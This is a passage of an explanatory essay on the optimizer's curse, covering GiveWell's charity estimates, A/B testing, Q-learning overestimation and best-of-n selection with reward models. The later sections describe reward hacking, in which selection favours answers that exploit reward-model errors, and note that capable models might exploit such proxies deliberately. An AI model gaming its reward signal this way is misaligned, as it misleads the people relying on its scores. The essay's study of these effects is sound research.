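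In 2022 GiveWell held a contest for criticism of its work. Noah Haber, one of the winners, argued that programmes that qualify for GiveWell's funding will tend to be those with lucky estimates, which favours programmes whose estimates are more uncertain. He proposed giving every key input a probability distribution, simulating each programme's cost-effectiveness many times, and basing decisions on a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th. Other entrants, including Alex Bates and a team led by Hannah Rokebrand, also wanted GiveWell to model its uncertainty explicitly. When GiveWell announced the results, it said Haber's entry might change its whole approach to uncertainty.

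GiveWell adopted part of the proposal. In 2023 it said it would publish ranges for its key inputs and run some simulations, but would keep ranking programmes by its best guesses. It reasoned that most of those guesses already include a correction, so penalizing uncertain programmes again would move the estimates away from what its staff believe.

For example, if GiveWell shrank its best guess of 1.4 per cent for deworming toward 1 per cent a second time, with the same weight of 0.04, it would get 1.02 per cent, and the trial would have almost no effect on the estimate.

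Ranking by the 20th percentile is also a poor substitute for shrinkage. Among the imaginary charities, a speculative one estimated at 500 lives and a grounded one estimated at 130 shrink to nearly the same value, 100 and 104. If the evaluator takes each charity's 20th percentile before shrinking, using only the noise in the raw estimate, she gets 332 and 88, which greatly overrates the speculative charity. If she takes it after shrinking, she gets 25 and 66, which underrates that charity. GiveWell says that if it started again from raw data, it would rather pull each programme's estimate toward a prior for that programme than use a fixed percentile.

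GiveWell prefers to correct the inputs because its staff have a better idea of how deworming could plausibly affect income than of how cost-effective a deworming programme could be. Correcting the inputs also lets donors look up GiveWell's best guess about income and disagree with it, which they couldn't do if GiveWell corrected only the final estimate.

This is a good answer for the inputs that GiveWell had already corrected, but it found some that it hadn't, and correcting those for the first time doesn't count anything twice. GiveWell had estimated mosquitoes' resistance to the insecticide on bed nets by averaging each country's test results, although in many countries these ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. It therefore cut the value of nets by 59 per cent in Chad and by 14 per cent in neighbouring Nigeria, and may have sent money to the wrong places as a result. It had also assumed that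 rotavirus causes 2 per cent of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36 per cent in Bauchi, Nigeria. A trial in India had found that a vaccine cut severe rotavirus illness by about half.

The corrections can be wrong too. If GiveWell's staff are too lenient about one programme, it will move up the ranking and be more likely to be chosen, just as it would after a lucky trial. A second correction for such errors would be legitimate in principle, because the first one introduced them and so can't have removed them. But it would require knowing how large these errors usually are, and GiveWell says it can't check most of its adjustments because it never observes the true values.

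Evidence can also be counted twice within a single adjustment. *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022), by the charity-research group SoGive, describes an informal method that GiveWell uses alongside the study of pathways. GiveWell's staff make a series of judgments about the evidence as a whole. SoGive decided against this method partly because it is hard to keep the same evidence from affecting several of the judgments. GiveWell's separate reduction for worm burden, however, doesn't repeat the replicability adjustment. According to GiveWell, worms were unusually common during the trial in Busia, Kenya, partly because of an El Niño event. Even a perfectly measured effect from that trial would therefore be too large for most of today's programmes.

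### Christian Smith's objection to invented priors

Christian Smith, who was an analyst at GiveWell for about two and a half years, doubts that charity evaluators can use the Bayesian correction in most cases. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he accepts that the curse is a serious problem and that the correction may be excellent for organisations with plenty of past data on both their estimates and the measured results. But most philanthropic programmes have never had their impact rigorously measured, and many of the causes that interest effective altruists are new.

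Smith calls the general use of the correction a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something people don't usually have, in this case a prior based on data. In his view, "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". When he tries to estimate the chance that somebody will develop a working emulation of a human brain in his lifetime, he thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. He doubts that such a number belongs in the same calculation as the odds of a coin toss.

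Smith also finds Karnofsky's position odd. If Karnofsky's intuitions amount to a prior, he should be able to draw it and do the calculation formally. If he can't, Smith thinks he is using ordinary good judgment and shouldn't call it Bayesian. Smith advises looking at an opportunity through several models, asking experts who think differently, and preferring projects that will produce results that can be checked.

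Smith quotes a reply from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that anyone who acts has to turn her uncertainty into some degree of belief. Smith disagrees, since people can decide without using probabilities. Readers of his essay also replied that a Bayesian treats shaky and solid probabilities differently, because she will revise the shaky ones much more readily when evidence arrives. Another reply was that Smith's alternatives have a similar curse. If a donor picks the charity that looks good under the most models, some of its success will be luck, and it will tend to do less well under the next model she tries.

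Smith seems right that a formula can make a guess look more reliable than it is. But that is a reason to try several priors and see whether the decision changes, rather than to leave the estimates uncorrected. If a speculative charity comes first only when α is above 0.8, the donor has learned something useful even though she can't say exactly what α is. If every value of α from 0.1 to 0.9 seems equally defensible and each leads to a different choice, the formula hasn't helped her, and she would do better to follow Smith's advice and look for projects with measurable results.

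### Are estimates of existential risk 50,000 times too high?

Evaluators have even less evidence when they estimate existential risks, the chances that various threats will wipe out humanity. The post *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, June 2026) simulates a researcher who ranks 100 such threats. Their true probabilities follow a heavy-tailed power law that starts at one in ten million, and each tenfold increase in probability makes a threat ten times rarer. The researcher's errors multiply or divide the true probability, and about 68 per cent of her estimates are within a factor of 100 of it.

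In a typical run, the threat at the top of her list seems to have about a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, but its true probability is closer to one in a million. The median overestimate is a factor of around 60,000, though it is as high as 100,000 in other runs in the post.

Most of this overestimate follows from the assumed size of the errors. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. One standard deviation of the errors is two orders of magnitude, so the largest error is about five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. The true probabilities vary much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 orders of magnitude, so they have little influence on which threat ranks first. The overestimate falls to a factor of about 1,000 with ten threats and rises to about a million with a thousand. Raising the standard deviation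 of the errors from two orders of magnitude to three multiplies the overestimate by roughly 100.

A commenter objected that these choices fully explain the result, since the real dangers must differ by far more than a factor of 100. Titotal replied with a run in which the true probabilities spanned seven orders of magnitude and the errors were smaller. The median overestimate was still a factor of more than 100, though this is several hundred times smaller than the one in the title.

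The headline figure is also a median, but an agent who maximizes expected value needs an average. Under titotal's default assumptions, a threat with an estimate of 1 per cent has a median true probability of about one in three million. The average is about one in 85,000, because a few of the threats with that estimate really are very dangerous. So the researcher should divide her estimate by about 850 rather than 30,000.

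Selection causes only part of the overestimate. The errors are symmetrical in orders of magnitude, so an estimate is as likely to be a hundred times too high as a hundred times too low, and the overestimates raise the average far more than the underestimates lower it. For a threat with a true probability of one in ten million, the average estimate is nearly 8,000 times too high before any ranking, even though titotal caps estimates at 100 per cent. The estimates are unbiased for the logarithm of the probability but not for the probability itself.

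Titotal also mixes 50 of these speculative threats with 50 grounded ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude instead of two. The leading speculative threat typically looks 175 times as dangerous as the leading grounded one but is actually a quarter as dangerous. For comparison, the philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. Titotal doesn't claim that Ord ranked the two risks wrongly, since that depends on how reliable he thinks each estimate is.

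Other commenters questioned how well the model fits the history. One argued that many people came to worry about AI independently, often before anyone had ranked the risks, and have revised their views as evidence came in. The simulation includes none of this. Titotal replies that the people who rank these risks are a close-knit group and could have inherited the same early mistake. He adds that debate may not correct it, citing a forecasting tournament in which participants with money at stake barely changed one another's minds. Either account could be right, and the model doesn't show which because it includes no evidence about particular threats.

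Another reader asked what justifies a common prior for threats or causes that differ so much. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer. As with the charities, the spread of the estimates doesn't show how much of it is error, and there is no record of past extinctions to check them against. Titotal says the power law is the assumption most likely to be wrong, and suggests a partial test in which a research group would rank events whose probabilities are already known. Until someone runs such a test, his post is good evidence that the curse could be enormous in this field, but much weaker evidence of its actual size.

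### Learning the prior from past experiments

A company that tests changes to its website can avoid most of these difficulties. It shows the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another, then compares their average spending. It can calculate the noise in that comparison from the number of users and how much their spending varies. If each group has n users and the standard deviation of their spending is s, the noise is s√(2/n). If s is five times average spending, about 3.1 million users in each group reduce the noise to 0.4 per cent of average spending.

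The company also needs the spread of true effects. It never sees these directly, but if the errors are independent of them, it can subtract the noise from the spread of its past estimates:

variance of true effects = variance of estimates − average noise variance.

Suppose a company has run 400 tests, whose estimated effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent. The noise in each test has a standard deviation of 0.4 per cent. The variance of the true effects is then 0.25 − 0.16, or 0.09, so their standard deviation is 0.3 per cent and α is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. The company should expect a change that seems to raise spending by 1 per cent to raise it by 0.36 per cent.

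Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because the prior comes from data. It needs a fair number of tests. With 400 tests and roughly normal effects, sampling error leaves α between about 0.31 and 0.40. With only ten tests, α could easily be anywhere from 0 to 0.57, even though the company knows the noise exactly. A charity evaluator with ten programmes would have the same problem even if she somehow knew the noise in each of her estimates.

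A company can also check its correction without knowing any true effect. It randomly splits the users in each old test into two halves, picks the winners using one half, and measures them again using the other. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the second measurement isn't inflated by the selection. In the example, each half has twice the noise variance of the full test, so a winner's second result should average 0.09/(0.09 + 0.32), or 22 per cent, of its first. If it averages 40 per cent, the company has misestimated the noise or the spread.

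A company that has run thousands of tests can use Tweedie's formula instead of assuming that true effects follow a bell curve, because it has enough past results to estimate the slope of the distribution of estimates directly. But few past tests had very large estimated effects, so the correction is least reliable for the largest estimates.

### The right correction depends on what the company wants to know

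Many companies launch a change only if its estimated effect is statistically significant, which usually means at least 1.96 times the noise. In the example, about 23 of the 400 changes pass. Their estimated effects add up to about 23 per cent, but their true effects total only about 8 per cent. If the company only wants an accurate total for its annual report, it can subtract the expected overestimate of the total without knowing which changes it overestimated.

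To decide what to launch, the company needs an estimate for each change. If launching costs nothing, every change with a positive estimate is worth launching, because shrinking a positive number toward zero leaves it positive. That would mean about 200 launches with a combined true effect of about 29 per cent, more than three times that of the significant changes alone. Requiring significance makes each launch more reliable but gives up many small gains. A company that saw its launched changes fall far short of their estimates and responded by requiring stronger evidence would gain even less in total.

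The correction affects the company's decision when launching a change costs money. If each launch costs as much as a 0.2 per cent gain is worth, the company should launch only changes whose corrected effect exceeds 0.2 per cent, which means an estimate above about 0.56 per cent. A company that took its estimates at face value would launch every change with an estimate above 0.2 per cent, and would lose money on many of those with estimates between 0.2 and 0.56 per cent. If the company can launch only one of several equally well-tested designs, the correction again makes no difference to its choice.

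This correction assumes that new tests resemble the old ones. A team trying radical redesigns may have a much wider spread of true effects than one adjusting the colour of buttons, so pooling their records would shrink the redesigns' estimated effects too much. Karnofsky had the same difficulty choosing which average to use as a prior, but the company can compare the two teams' records to see whether they differ. A two-week test can also mislead if users click on something only because it is new. Adding more users won't fix that, but the company can keep a random group of customers on the old version for a year and compare them with everyone else.

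GiveWell can make only limited versions of these checks. It could split the Kenyan participants into two halves, but both halves lived through the same El Niño and had the same treatment, so the comparison would reveal sampling error but not whether Busia was an unusual place to run the trial. To find that out, GiveWell would need many long-term trials of deworming in different places, and it has only one. Cohen mentions a further survey of the same participants, which could improve the estimate of what happened in Busia. A company that launches its 23 winners can learn within a year whether they are delivering 23 per cent or 8, and can change its α before the next round. GiveWell still can't tell whether 0.13 is too high or too low, twenty years after the children in Busia took their tablets.

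## Q-learning and the overestimates of a machine that maximizes at every step

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in an environment, such as a video game, and learns from numerical rewards which action in each situation will bring the most reward in the long run. Q-learning, a standard method for doing this, takes the highest of several noisy estimates and immediately uses it to calculate another estimate, whereas a company that picks winners from its experiments can measure them again before relying on them.

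Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action *a* in each situation *s*. Suppose the agent takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. It then calculates a target:

target = r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) among the next actions a′).

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the reward is 2, γ is 0.9 and the estimates for the three actions available in the next state are 3, 5 and 4, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 5, or 6.5. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way toward 6.5.

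The formula should use the true value of the best next action, but it uses the highest estimate instead. If three next actions are all worth zero and the noise has a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85, as with Smith and Winkler's three options. The target is therefore too high by 0.85γ on average. This error enters the agent's estimate for the action it just took, which the agent then compares with other estimates when it calculates a target for the preceding step.

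### A three-round game in which nothing is worth anything

Suppose an agent plays a game with three rounds and chooses one of three buttons in each. No button ever earns a reward, so every true value is zero. Pressing a button in round 1 or 2 leads at random to one of many situations in the next round. The agent's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of one, and the agent does not discount future rewards.

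Take three situations in round 3, with these estimates for their buttons:

- −0.6, 0.3 and 1.2
- 0.9, −1.1 and 0.1
- −0.2, 0.4 and −0.8

The nine estimates average almost exactly zero, but the highest in each situation are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4, which average 0.83. If a button in round 2 leads to these three situations equally often, its average target is 0.83. The agent's estimates for the round 2 buttons add new errors to targets like this one, and it again takes the highest of three. Over many such games, the averages are:

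| Round | True value of each button | Average estimate of a button | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.69 | 2.54 |

Before its first move, the agent expects to earn 2.54 from a game that pays nothing.

If only the round 3 estimates were noisy, the overestimate would be 0.85 in rounds 2 and 1 as well, because averaging over many situations cancels the noise but not the bias. If there were also no chance events, each sequence of buttons would lead to its own ending, and the agent would be taking the highest of 27 estimates, which averages 2.00.

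The discount factor γ limits the build-up. In a very long game with the same noise at every step, the overestimate in the target approaches γ/(1 − γ) times the overestimate from a single maximum, which is 19 times if γ is 0.95 and 99 times if γ is 0.99.

### Why averaging over more cases doesn't help

Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* describes the same difficulty in decision trees. A tree with only choices is simple to evaluate because the maximum of several maxima is the overall maximum, and a tree with only chance events is simple because an average of averages is an average. Neither shortcut works when choices and chance events alternate.

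Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2007), in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, describe two ways of teaching mathematics, each of which works better in some school districts. A planner wants to know what the national average score would be if every district used its better method. Suppose pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and she tests each method on three pupils per district. Each method's average in a district then has a standard error of about 8.7 points. If the methods are equally good in every district, taking the higher average in each one inflates her national estimate by about five points, whether she studies 20 districts or 2,000. Testing more pupils in each district would reduce the bias.

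In simulations with 20 districts, Rogard and colleagues found that shrinking the estimates with a hierarchical Bayesian model reduced the bias and variance of the estimated total. The shrinkage helped less consistently with choosing the better method in each district.

Gelman's point that the curse doesn't imply bad decisions applies to the choice within a district. But in Q-learning, the inflated value of one choice also affects earlier choices. Suppose one door leads to a sure reward of 1 and another leads to rooms with ten worthless buttons each. If the estimates have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten averages 1.54, so the agent will learn to prefer the rooms.

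### Robots that value being further from the goal

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this problem in Q-learning. Most tasks have too many situations to store in a table, so programs use neural networks or other approximations, whose errors act as noise. If there are n equally good actions and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high on average by

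γε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

Thrun and Schwartz then consider an agent that receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. With γ at 0.95, the action that reaches the goal is worth 1, the action before it 0.95, and the one before that about 0.90. The agent finds the goal by following these rising values. If there are five actions and ε is 0.1, taking each maximum can add as much as 0.067 before discounting. In the worst case, the three values become 1, 1.013 and 1.026, and the agent prefers to be further from the goal. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, they calculated that learning could be expected to fail, whatever the discount, unless the errors stayed below 0.0094, about one per cent of the reward.

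These are deliberately unfavourable cases. They expected the bias to be close to its maximum in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and much smaller in games with few good moves. In their own simulation of a robot steering around an obstacle, even the most successful of six approximation methods failed completely when γ was 0.98. Another method often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

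The problem also occurs without neural networks. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), Hado van Hasselt cited Smith and Winkler for the proof that such a maximum is biased, and tested Q-learning on roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away with nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 trials of every action, with γ at 0.95, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67, so an agent acting on these values would always bet rather than walk away.

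These estimates fall slowly because each is the plain average of all its targets so far, including the early ones, when some bet had usually just won. At trial n, a new target is only about 5 per cent below the current estimate and has a weight of 1/n, so halving the estimates would take roughly a million times as many trials. Giving recent targets more weight brought the estimates down to a little under $10.

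Some overoptimism can help an agent by encouraging it to try actions it knows little about. But van Hasselt points out that Q-learning can also overestimate actions the agent has already tried many thousands of times.

### Letting one estimator choose and another value the choice

Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and works as follows:

1. After each experience, the agent picks one table at random to update. Suppose it picks A.
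2. It finds the next action with the highest estimate in A.
3. It looks up that action's estimate in B.
4. It uses B's estimate to calculate the target for A.

When the agent updates B, the tables swap roles. Each experience updates only one table, so the two have separate errors. The agent can average the two tables when it decides how to act. The method resembles a company picking winners with half its users and measuring those winners again with the other half.

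With three worthless actions and noise with a standard deviation of one in each table, the highest estimate in A averages 0.85. But B's estimate for the same action has no upward bias. It averages zero, the true value, because a positive error in A doesn't make a positive error in B more likely.

If the actions' true values differ, using two tables can replace the upward bias with a downward one. Suppose the true values are −1, 0 and 1. The highest estimate in table A averages 1.22, so ordinary Q-learning would overestimate the best action by 0.22. (The average disappointment is larger, 0.54, because the chosen action is not always the best.) The action with the highest estimate in A is the best one 73 per cent of the time and the worst about 5 per cent, so the chosen action's true value averages 0.68. Table B's estimate for that action also averages 0.68, which is right for the chosen action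 but 0.32 too low for the best one. The downward bias is zero only if the action chosen from A is always truly best, as it must be when all the actions are equal.

Separating the two jobs doesn't improve A's choice, which still depends on A's noisy estimates. Those estimates are noisier than a single table's would be after the same amount of experience, because A learns from only half of it. This is partly why van Hasselt says Double Q-learning isn't a full solution. He proves that it eventually reaches the correct values if the agent stores them in a table and keeps trying every action, but ordinary Q-learning does too.

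In the roulette test, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning. In a small grid world, where each step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random, it also received far more reward. Yet after 10,000 steps, its estimate of the starting position's value was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's. An agent can choose well with inaccurate estimates if they put the actions in roughly the right order.

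### The effect on Atari scores

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, looked for the bias in DQN, a program that used a neural network to play 49 Atari games. They compared its value estimates with the discounted rewards it went on to earn, and found overestimates in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the estimates grew enormously during training, and the scores fell as they did so.

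The games were deterministic, so random rewards couldn't explain the overestimates. Any inaccuracy in the estimates can cause them. For example, if the errors for three equally good actions are +1, +1 and −2, they average zero, but the highest estimate is 1 too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues also fitted curves to exact values at selected points and still got overestimates between those points. A more flexible curve matched the points better but produced larger overestimates elsewhere.

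DQN already calculated its targets with an older copy of its network, refreshed every 10,000 steps. A new version, Double DQN, chose the next action with the current network and valued it with the older copy. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, the median score across the games rose from 93.5 to 114.7. When the programs started from positions that human players had reached, the median rose from 47.5 to 88.4.

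Both programs used the same settings apart from the target, so this is good evidence that the overestimates did harm. But they didn't do harm in every game. DQN played Pong optimally despite overestimating slightly, and Double DQN did worse than DQN in several games, including Centipede, where it scored 21 to DQN's 63.

### Overestimation in recent systems

Double DQN's two networks aren't independent, since one is an old copy of the other. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of estimates that shared most of one network, and used each set to value the actions chosen using the other. This reduced the overestimates in 42 games and improved performance in 47.

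Completely separate networks reduced the overestimates further and often produced underestimates, but scores improved less overall, by 23 per cent over Double DQN compared with 31 per cent. Giving each of those networks its own store of experience reduced the estimates again and made performance much worse. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that less overestimation doesn't necessarily mean better play, because changes that make the estimates more independent can also make learning harder.

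More experience reduces the bias, but slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that in a simple problem with k actions, Q-learning's average overestimate after n episodes is at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This matches the earlier cases. Dividing n episodes among k actions leaves each estimate with noise of about σ√(k/n), and the highest of k estimates is too high by roughly √(log k) times that, so halving the bias takes four times as many episodes.

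Programmers could avoid taking the maximum by using the average value of the actions the agent currently tends to take. But when *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) compared the two methods in an experiment with noise added to the values, the one that took the maximum learned faster, though it settled on values that were too high.

Planning ahead can make the overestimates worse. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added a search to MR.Q, a program that controls simulated robots. The search predicts the results of many three-step action sequences, uses a learned value function to estimate what will follow, and favours the sequences with the highest totals. On one set of tasks, it lowered MR.Q's average score from 1.46 to 0.67, where 1 is the score of an older algorithm.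 MR.Q's predictions were about as accurate as those of a similar program that benefited from search.

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to overestimation. MR.Q learns its values using the actions its usual policy would take, but the search finds other actions, whose estimated values are less reliable. As with the speculative charities, the noisiest estimates have the best chance of being the highest.

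Their remedy is to train ten value functions and use the lowest of the ten estimates. If the estimates were independent and unbiased, and had noise with a standard deviation of one, the lowest would be 1.54 too low on average. With a standard deviation of three, it would be 4.6 too low. The method therefore penalizes most heavily the actions on which the value functions disagree most. Unlike shrinkage, it can never raise a low estimate.

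With this change and a few smaller ones, the score rose to 1.54. Using two value functions instead of ten lowered it by 0.63, so the pessimism accounts for much of the recovery. On another set of tasks, the program scored 0.84 without search, 0.65 with it and 0.81 with both search and the remedy, so search still didn't help there. Chang and colleagues had no prior from which to work out how pessimistic to be, but they could run the program with 2, 5, 10 and 20 value functions and compare the scores. Performance improved up to about ten and then levelled off.

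## Goodhart's law and the choice of the best of many AI answers

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give many different answers to the same question. In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes n answers, a second program scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The second program is usually a *reward model*, a neural network that learns to predict which answers people will like by training on their choices between pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of ways to fit language models to human preferences, notes that the method is simple, works with almost any language model and needs no further training.

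The score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the value one cares about. A Q-learning agent keeps receiving real rewards, which can eventually correct an estimate that is too high. A reward model receives no such correction while it is being used to choose answers, and scoring the same answer again repeats the same error.

The optimizer's curse implies that the chosen answer will usually be worse than its score suggests. Experiments have found a more damaging effect, in which the chosen answers often get better at first and then worse as n grows, even though their scores keep rising. This is a strong form of Goodhart's law, and noise in the scores doesn't always explain it.

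### An experiment with a stand-in for human judgment

Studying the effect with human judges would be expensive, because people would have to rate the chosen answers at every value of n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. A version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers. The researchers then picked the answer with the highest proxy score and checked its gold score.

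They needed a measure of how far selection moves the chosen answers away from typical ones. Let u be the share of the language model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, a given u is n × u^(n − 1) times as likely as for a random answer, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is the average logarithm of that ratio among the chosen answers. The logarithm of u averages −1/n for the highest of n, so

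KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If d is the square root of this divergence, and A and B are constants fitted separately for each proxy model, the gold scores closely followed the curve

gold score = d(A − Bd),

where an average answer has a score of zero.

| n | log n − (n − 1)/n | d | Average highest of n standard normal draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.51 |
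| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 4.27 |

The last column is always about 1.3 times d, so if proxy scores follow a bell curve, the proxy score of the chosen answer rises roughly in proportion to d. The gold score also rises this way at first, but the term with B bends it downward. It peaks at d = A/2B and returns to zero at twice that distance. After the peak, it falls slowly as n grows. If the peak is at 100 answers, the chosen answers lose half of their improvement in gold score by about 100,000 answers and all of it by about five million.

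Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000, so its fit is unlikely to be an accident of the data. Larger proxy models had smaller values of B, so their gold scores fell less steeply. More training data also helped, although proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger language model wrote better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d. The gold score also rose and then fell when Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximize the proxy score.

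The experiment is a good test of what happens when one model imitates another, but the gold model itself only imitates people's judgments. One of the test questions asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, though most people would not prefer it. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions, but this example shows how the gold score can rise while the answer gets worse.

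### Later experiments with best-of-n

Researchers can check the answers to mathematics problems, so they don't need a gold model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a publicly available reward model to score answers from a language model with three billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the highest-scoring answer gave 79.3 per cent accuracy at the best value of n but 71.5 per cent at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. The optimizer's curse makes the peak figures slightly too high, since each is the highest of several measured accuracies, but the margins of error are about one percentage point, much smaller than these falls.

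Yu and colleagues reduced the damage by penalizing unusual answers. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from each answer's score. Accuracy at n = 512 rose to 81.1 per cent on GSM8K and to 11 per cent on BigBench-Hard. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy was higher still, at 22.1 per cent, when they ignored the reward model and chose the answer on which the network made the smallest error. But always choosing the most typical answer gives an exceptionally good answer no advantage.

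A gentler method, *soft* best-of-n, picks an answer at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so higher-scoring answers are more likely to be chosen. With scores of 0, 1 and 2 and λ set to 1, the probabilities are 9, 24 and 67 per cent. With λ set to 5, the top answer gets over 99 per cent. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, recommend this method as a hedge against the optimizer's curse, which they call the winner's curse. They also offer an algorithm that finds the best n or λ from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, though someone still has to judge that sample properly.

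Khalaf and colleagues call their main theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows for steady improvement. According to the theorem, as n grows, the average quality of the chosen answers either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. That seems too broad. Suppose quality and error are independent and both have a standard deviation of one, but one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase to which the reward model gives 20 extra points, whatever the answer's quality. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers then has an average quality of 2.1, and the highest-scoring of 30,000 only 0.65, because the winner nearly always contains the phrase. With a million answers, about a hundred contain it, and selection among those brings the average back up to 1.8. Quality can therefore rise, fall and rise again, so a developer who finds one peak can't assume that quality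 keeps falling beyond it.

The same problem occurs in robotics. *Vision-language-action models* turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and a developer can have them propose several movements and carry out the one with the highest predicted score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that proposing more movements increasingly favoured those with overoptimistic scores. Soft selection helped only modestly with 75 candidates, and no single setting was best on both measures for every type of error.

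Developers can also use a language model to propose changes to an AI system, then test the changes and keep the one that scores best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that the test overstates the gain from that change, just as the estimates overstated the value of the top charity. If ten changes have measured effects with a standard deviation of two points, and a quarter of the variance comes from real differences, the top-scoring change appears 3.1 points better than the average one but is really only about 0.8 points better. Errors shared by all the changes can add to the overstatement, but they average zero if the developer tests on fresh questions.

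The optimizer's curse can arise even with a single proposal, because the developer is still choosing between the proposed change and the old system. Suppose a change makes the system one point worse, and the test has noise with a standard deviation of one point. A developer who accepts any change that appears to be an improvement will accept this one about 16 per cent of the time. In those cases the test overstates the change's effect by 1.53 points on average, so the loss of one point looks like a gain of about half a point. If most proposals are harmful, a loop that accepts every apparent improvement can make the system steadily worse.

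### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Several different things can go wrong when somebody optimizes a proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so an option with a very high score has probably had some luck.
- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the goal among ordinary options but not among extreme ones. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better from examples of up to a page, then favour answers that go on for twenty.
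- *Causal*: somebody changes the proxy without changing the goal in the same way. A teacher who raises her pupils' marks doesn't teach them anything.
- *Adversarial*: another agent exploits the proxy for purposes of its own. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The optimizer's curse is the regressional kind of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant say it is unavoidable with any inexact measure, although correctly shrinking the estimates removes the average disappointment.

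Gao and colleagues use the same categories to interpret their curve. They attribute the gap between the proxy score and the straight part of the gold curve to regressional effects, and most of the later fall to extremal effects. They also give a causal example, in which long answers tend to be informative and the reward model learns to favour length itself. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, choosing among finished answers isn't causal, because it doesn't change any of them, but instructing the language model to write longer answers would be. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to exploit the proxy deliberately, and warned that their curve might not hold for more capable models.

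### Why ordinary noise doesn't make harder selection harmful

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, as the example of the thirty charities shows. When true values and errors are independent and follow bell curves, the overestimate and the true gain grow in a constant ratio. A millionth answer adds almost nothing, but choosing from more answers never lowers the expected true value of the one chosen. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the regressional model, and infer that the fall in their gold scores must have another cause, either a different distribution of noise or another kind of Goodhart effect.

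Selecting more strictly for high scores lowers quality only if answers with very high scores are worse on average than answers with somewhat lower ones. This can happen because extreme scoring errors are too common or because the errors depend on the quality of the answer.

### What happens when errors have heavy tails

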